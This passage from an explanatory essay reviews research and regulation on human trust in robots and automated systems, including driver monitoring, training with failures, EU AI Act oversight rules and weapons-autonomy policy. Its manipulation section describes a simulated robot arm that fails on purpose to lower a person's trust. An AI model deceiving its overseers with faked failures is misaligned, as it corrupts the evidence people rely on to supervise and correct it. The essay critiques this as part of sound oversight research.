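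A robot can also act on its own uncertainty instead of just displaying it. Pagliarani and colleagues propose that before each movement a robot should predict a lower limit for its safety margin, for instance that the arm will stay at least 10 centimetres from the packer's hand. At 95% confidence, the real margin should fall below that limit in no more than 5% of test runs. When the robot can't predict a positive margin, it should choose another movement or a fallback such as stopping. They have not tested this on people, but it doesn't require the packer to notice a display in time.

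Makers can also tell people in advance what a robot can't do. In a study by Khastgir and colleagues, which Wischnewski and colleagues review, people learned about the abilities and limits of an automated vehicle. Their trust rose in both a more capable and a less capable vehicle, yet they had fewer accidents with the less capable one. Someone who looked only at the trust ratings might have concluded that the information caused overtrust.

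Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested how seeing a model's limits affects lay users. The model was not a robot but software that looked for skin cancer in photographs. In October 2025, 418 people in the UK each judged 15 of its predictions, which came with a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the result. Beforehand, one group saw no examples, and three others saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. A fifth group also saw that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction, even though the skin was the same.

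Compared with seeing no examples, learning about this weakness changed how people rated individual predictions but did not reliably change their answers to a general trust questionnaire. It had a statistically significant effect on the calibration of their trust ratings for only three of the researchers' six measures of the software's performance. Calibration also did not improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because nobody told participants which predictions were right.

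Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people experienced mattered more than what they had learned beforehand. The set of 15 cases explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust ratings were calibrated, while the information added about 3%. But much of that gap arises because the researchers measured calibration as the distance between a person's rating and the software's performance, which differed from set to set. For the ratings themselves, the set of cases explained about 6% of the variation and the information about 5%. Participants also never had to accept or reject a prediction, so the study can't show whether learning about the weakness would stop anyone from following a wrong one.

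### Explanations that persuade and displays that inform

Explanations can make people follow a robot without helping them judge it. In the 2020 study *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues had people recruited online move through a simulated office. A scripted robot first led them to a meeting room, making an unnecessary figure of eight on the way. Then an emergency began, and the robot pointed one way while a crowd ran the other. The robot's on-screen message differed between groups of participants.

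| What the robot's message offered | People who followed the robot |
|---|---|
| No message (from an earlier experiment) | 7 of 59 |
| An invitation to follow | 13 of 59 |
| The same, "because I am a robot" | 15 of 60 |
| The same, "because I am an emergency robot" | 19 of 60 |
| The same, "because I know the closest exit" | 26 of 59 |

The last message raised the share of people who followed the robot from 12% to 44%, although the robot's exit was no closer than the crowd's. The empty reason, "because I am a robot", worked about as well as the plain invitation, so the study gives little support to the idea that any reason will persuade people. In a second experiment, a long explanation persuaded no more people to follow the robot than a short one, and those who read the long one took about seven seconds longer to get out.

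The robot never pointed to a blocked exit in these experiments, so they can't show whether its explanations would have led people into danger. But a robot with an outdated map could display the same message, so the explanation probably raises *F* along with *H*. Nayyar and colleagues also warn that people may follow vacuous or incorrect explanations. They had planned to repeat the study with physical robots but postponed it because of COVID-19.

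Other explanations have worked better. Wischnewski and colleagues mention one study in which visual explanations improved calibration and another in which explanations helped only when the system was unreliable. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see more of a model's workings were worse at catching its mistakes, possibly because they had too much to take in.

Showing people the data behind a decision has a clearer advantage, because the data can look different when the decision is wrong. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes an experiment with 48 people who had experience of air traffic control. Software advised them how to keep aircraft apart. After a long run of good advice, it recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent one aircraft towards another. Half the participants had an extra display showing the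 aircraft's heights, which the usual radar screen doesn't show clearly. That half coped much better than the others with the bad advice and slightly better with routine traffic.

That result nearly passes the test, since the display reduced the harm from wrong advice without making people worse at using right advice. The display suited this failure particularly well because it showed the vertical dimension, where the danger was. The packer's equivalent would be the live picture from the robot's camera. If oil smears the lens, she can see the blur, whereas a sentence explaining that the robot found no crack would be the same with or without the oil.

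Designers can also give the robot less to do. Wickens describes another experiment, in which people steered a simulated NASA robot arm by hand, steered it along an orange guiding line, or let an autopilot follow the line. After six faultless trials, wrong coordinates made the line lead into a table, and the proximity warning also failed. The autopilot gave the best results while the line was correct but the worst when it was wrong. The guiding line alone improved routine work and added little harm when it failed. Choosing the line over the autopilot therefore sacrifices some speed and accuracy in routine work but reduces the harm from a failure.

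Pagliarani and colleagues want robots to show people what they will do next mainly through motion, rather than lights or speech. They distinguish legible motion, which reveals the robot's goal early, from predictable motion, which matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect. An arm that swings wide to the left from the start shows early that it is heading for the left bin, but the exaggerated path may surprise a packer who already knew that and expected it to go straight there.

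### Practising with real failures

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether experiencing failures in training works better than hearing about them. Twenty-four engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life support system, and the analysis included 23 of them. A software aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check the system themselves. During training, the aid then missed two of the ten faults for half the students and worked perfectly for the rest.

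In the main session, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then stayed silent about the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% missed that fault, compared with 18% of those who had practised with silent failures. When the aid missed another fault later, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second missed it too. The first group had learned from one real failure what they hadn't learned from the warning. People need to experience a failure, and training can let them do so where a missed fault harms nobody.

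The students who had practised with failures also looked up about a third more information while everything seemed normal (19 items a minute against 14), and catching silent failures requires this extra checking.

The benefit did not carry over to another kind of failure. At the end, the aid named the wrong fault, and 74% of all students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students who had practised with wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more carefully but did not watch more closely for missed alarms. So someone who has trained with a humanoid that drops boxes may be no better prepared for one that misunderstands an instruction, and trainers need to stage each important kind of failure.

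About a fifth of those who accepted the wrong diagnosis had first looked at every reading that would have exposed it. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey later varied how long people worked with such an aid before it failed and whether they had seen it fail before. Seeing failures had stronger effects than time spent with the aid, which supports including failures in training. Neither experiment can show whether the lesson would last through a year in which the robot never fails, since the students in the 2008 experiment met the silent failure within hours of their training.

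### Deciding first, taking turns and finding planted faults

Some designs make people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, and both Wischnewski and colleagues and Ventura and colleagues cite work in which it reduced overreliance. But it didn't prevent overreliance in the simulated drone missions, where participants also answered first and usually changed their answer when the guessing robot disagreed. Answering first lets people notice a disagreement, but they still need evidence about whether they or the robot is right.

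Having people decide before they see the robot's answer seems best suited to inspection. In the circuit-board experiment, people who saw the robot's marks while searching missed more of the defects it hadn't marked than people working alone did. A factory could hide the marks until the inspector had finished. This should add little searching time, since people who saw the marks still searched nearly the whole board. Inspectors would also regularly find defects themselves. If they searched as well as people did alone, they and the robot together would miss about 0.8% of defects instead of 1.8%. Nobody has tested this on that task, and inspectors might still relax, knowing the robot had also looked. The method wouldn't work in a moving car, because a driver can't give an answer before each turn of the wheel.

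Briefly doing a task by hand can restore people's attention to the software that usually does it. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy used a flight simulation like the one in which researchers had first shown complacency. Halfway through, they gave some participants the engine monitoring back for ten minutes. Once the software resumed the task, those participants caught more of its failures than people who had never had the task back.

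A factory that copied this by switching its robot off would probably miss more defects. In the circuit-board figures, a person working alone misses about 15% of defects. If she worked without the robot for ten minutes of every hour, and was then attentive enough to miss only 0.8% during the other fifty, the average would be about 3.2%, worse than the 1.8% without any turns. The robot should therefore keep inspecting in the background during her turn, so that someone can compare the results afterwards. Workers can also swap jobs, ideally about every half hour, before the decline that Mackworth measured sets in.

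Airport security staff face a similar problem, because real weapons are very rare in luggage. Many airports use software that adds images of weapons to X-ray pictures of real bags and then tells the screener that the weapon was a test. A factory could do the same by placing cracked castings among the ones the robot has passed.

Planted faults let a manager measure how often a packer catches the cracks a robot misses, which would otherwise be hard to do. If one casting in 1,000 is cracked and the robot misses one crack in 100, an undetected crack reaches the packer once in 100,000 castings, so testing the packer on 200 of them would take 20 million castings. If the manager plants 200 cracked castings and the packer finds 160, the manager can estimate that the packer detects roughly 74% to 85% of such cracks.

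They may also keep the packer in the vigilance example from becoming reluctant to report cracks. If she kept flagging castings as readily as she did early in her shift, then in 10,000 castings with ten cracked ones, she would catch one or two more cracks but wrongly flag about 340 more sound castings. This is worthwhile if letting one cracked brake part through does more harm than about 230 unnecessary rechecks.

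The planted faults also have to resemble the ones the robot actually misses, or staff will learn to spot only the planted ones.

### Monitoring the driver

Carmakers can't test a driver's attention by staging hazards on public roads, so they monitor the driver. A sensor in the steering wheel can detect touch or turning force, and a camera can estimate where the driver's head and eyes are pointing. If the driver looks away or lets go for too long, the car gives escalating warnings, like those in the Teslas that volunteers drove for a month. As those volunteers soon learned, it is easier to satisfy a wheel sensor than a camera without paying attention.

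A camera that triggered an alarm could have helped in Tempe, where the safety driver kept looking down, but drivers who are watching the road may still not act. In 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues published three test-track experiments with 106 people who supervised a very reliable automated car. After about half an hour, the car in front pulled out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a large bag that the automation did not avoid. Reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits to some of them, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

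Victor and colleagues conclude that, besides looking at the hazard, drivers have to understand that they need to act. Many who crashed had apparently expected the car to deal with it. Driver monitoring therefore addresses distraction much better than overtrust. A camera can detect that a driver did not look, but not whether she noticed a hazard or was ready to brake for it.

### Robots that plan around a person's trust

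Engineers can make the robot adjust to the person instead of adjusting the person to the robot. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner for a robot arm that clears three bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the arm reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or take the object herself. The person and the robot share a score that depends on the outcome.

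| | Robot clears it | Robot drops it | Person takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can of fish | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

The planner works in four steps:

1. It estimates the person's trust on a scale from 1 to 7. It can't observe trust, so it gives each level a probability and updates these when she intervenes or holds back.
2. It predicts whether she will intervene. The model assumes that higher trust makes her think success more likely and that she weighs this against the points at stake.
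3. It predicts how her trust will change. In the data that Chen and colleagues collected, successes raised trust, failures lowered it, and interventions left it level or slightly lower.
4. It chooses the action that should bring the most points over the whole task, including any later benefit from a change in trust.

This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process, which means planning a series of actions when part of the situation, here trust, is hidden.

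For the prediction in step 2, let *b* be the person's belief that the robot will succeed with an object. The value she expects from leaving it alone is

*V* = *b* × (points for success) + (1 − *b*) × (points for failure)

and the model gives the probability that she leaves it alone as

1 / (1 + e^(−*V*))

Someone who thinks the robot has a 90% chance of succeeding with the wine glass expects to gain 1.8 points by letting it try, and does so 86% of the time. Someone who puts the chance at 70% expects to lose 0.6 points and lets it try 35% of the time. Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to a new partner being either person. If she lets it take the glass, it should raise the probability that she is the more trusting one to 71%. If she intervenes, it should lower that probability to 18%.

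Chen and colleagues compared this planner with one that ignored trust and went for the most valuable object first. They tested both planners with 201 people who watched videos online and 20 people with a real arm. The trust-aware robot began with the bottles and left the glass until last. Online, people intervened 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass. With the real arm, nobody intervened on the can, and interventions on the glass fell by 71%. Teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly more points in both experiments.

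The arm never dropped anything in these experiments, so every intervention was a mistake. The experiments show that the planner can reduce undertrust, but not whether people would still stop the arm when it was about to fail. They also do not show that the reduction came from estimating trust. They did not test a fixed rule to start with the easy objects, which an engineer could write without estimating trust. Average trust did not differ significantly between the two versions. The model that included trust also predicted people's behaviour only slightly better than one that left it out, although it had more adjustable values.

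*Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) applies the approach to a robot that meets incidents as it moves through a shared space. The robot updates its estimate of the person's trust based on the kind of incident, whether the person took over, and whether the robot handled the incident.

### When does managing trust become manipulation?

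Chen and colleagues also simulated an arm that would drop the glass nine times out of ten, and allowed it to fail on purpose. It first reached for the can to gauge how much the person trusted it. If she let it proceed, it failed with the bottles so that she would trust it less and stop it from taking the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this planner averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for one designed to maximize trust, but they never tested it on people. The gap is modest, but it illustrates that more trust is not always better for the team.

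Chen and colleagues describe this as calibrating trust, and it brings the person's trust closer to what the arm can do with a glass. But it does so with false evidence, which leads her to believe that the arm can't pick up bottles when it can. The model represents trust as a single number, so it doesn't capture that her view of one ability became more accurate while her view of another became less accurate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a model with separate kinds of trust might be more accurate.

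The trick also depends on secrecy. The model assumes that people don't expect the robot to deceive them. Once people know that the robot sometimes drops things on purpose, they can learn much less from any drop, including an accidental one that should worry them.

Starting with the bottles is easier to defend because the robot does succeed with them. But this success can still mislead a person who takes it as proof that the robot can handle glass. The planner avoids exploiting that mistake only if its estimate of the robot's success rate is accurate, and the estimate may be wrong if the arm's camera is dirty.

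The simulated arm resorted to deception partly because it couldn't speak and had to reach for every object at some point. If it could have asked the person to take the glass, and she had agreed and let it clear the rest, the team would have scored 2.9 points under the simulation's rules. A robot that can truthfully say it is likely to drop a glass has little reason to mislead people by dropping a bottle.

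The greater danger lies in who chooses the planner's reward. Chen and colleagues rewarded it for the team's results, but a company could reward it for fewer interventions or more hours of use. The robot would then act to raise trust whether or not its ability justified more. One reasonable rule would let a robot choose the order of its tasks and when to give true information, forbid it to fake failures or successes, and require its maker to tell users that the robot is estimating their trust.

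### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Lawmakers have mostly relied on human supervision as a safeguard. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret and overrule its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

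These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is part of regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. A type of system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt unless its maker significantly changes the design. A hospital could therefore keep using an older model of robot for years without Article 14 applying to it, although different rules cover systems meant for public authorities.

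Article 14 of the EU AI Act directly covers fewer robots than its wording suggests. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. It leaves cars mainly to vehicle safety law, and lawmakers must take the same principles into account when they next revise that law. Industrial robots were long disputed. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) reports that the European Parliament wanted to exempt machinery and other regulated products because existing safety laws already covered them. The final law amends the Machinery Regulation as well as the AI Act (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Before it was adopted, Tech Jacks Solutions reported that AI machinery would move to the group of products governed mainly by sector rules, but described this as unconfirmed. A factory owner would need to check the final text to know whether Article 14 applies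 to a robot arm.

There is little evidence that awareness of automation bias prevents it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions do not prevent it. In the spacecraft simulation, the students who most often missed the first silent failure had been explicitly warned to check the aid. There is better evidence for displaying the underlying data and for practice with failures, and a provider could use both to meet the article's other requirements. But the same amending law weakened a separate duty to make sure that staff understand AI. Caroli says this duty is now closer to requiring an effort than requiring a result.

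An inspector could judge oversight by how many planted errors supervisors catch under a normal workload and how many of the robot's correct decisions they overrule.

### UN rules on driver assistance

United Nations Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, sets rules for approving cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. The car must monitor whether the driver's hands and eyes are engaged, warn her with increasing urgency if they are not, and bring itself to a stop if she doesn't respond. Manufacturers must not describe the system in ways that mislead drivers about its abilities, and must report safety problems that emerge in use. The EU's delay doesn't affect this regulation. The United States doesn't take part in the agreement behind it, so the regulation did not govern the American cars in the crashes described earlier.

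Drivers usually comply with such warnings, but the month with the Teslas and the test-track crashes show that compliance guarantees little.

Regulation No. 157, which covers takeover cars, sets the ten-second minimum mentioned earlier and requires the car to keep checking that the driver is available. People respond to signals fairly well, as the Tempe safety driver did earlier in her trip, but the rule works only if the car detects when it is in difficulty.

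### Directive 3000.09

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, covers autonomy in weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. The directive also calls for realistic testing, operator training, controls that operators can readily understand, clear feedback on what the system is doing, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

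Several of these requirements address causes of the Patriot shootings, such as unsuitable training and too little information about nearby aircraft. The air traffic experiment also provides some support for clear feedback. It is much less certain that a trained operator can exercise good judgment within a minute. Soldiers might do better than the students and members of the public who deferred to the guessing robot in the simulated drone missions, although the Patriot crews were also soldiers.

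The directive doesn't specify how often an operator must catch wrong targets for the level of judgment to count as appropriate. Testers could measure how often crews catch them by adding false targets to exercises without warning, after long periods in which the system has worked perfectly. They would count the false targets the crew refuses to fire on and the real threats it lets through.
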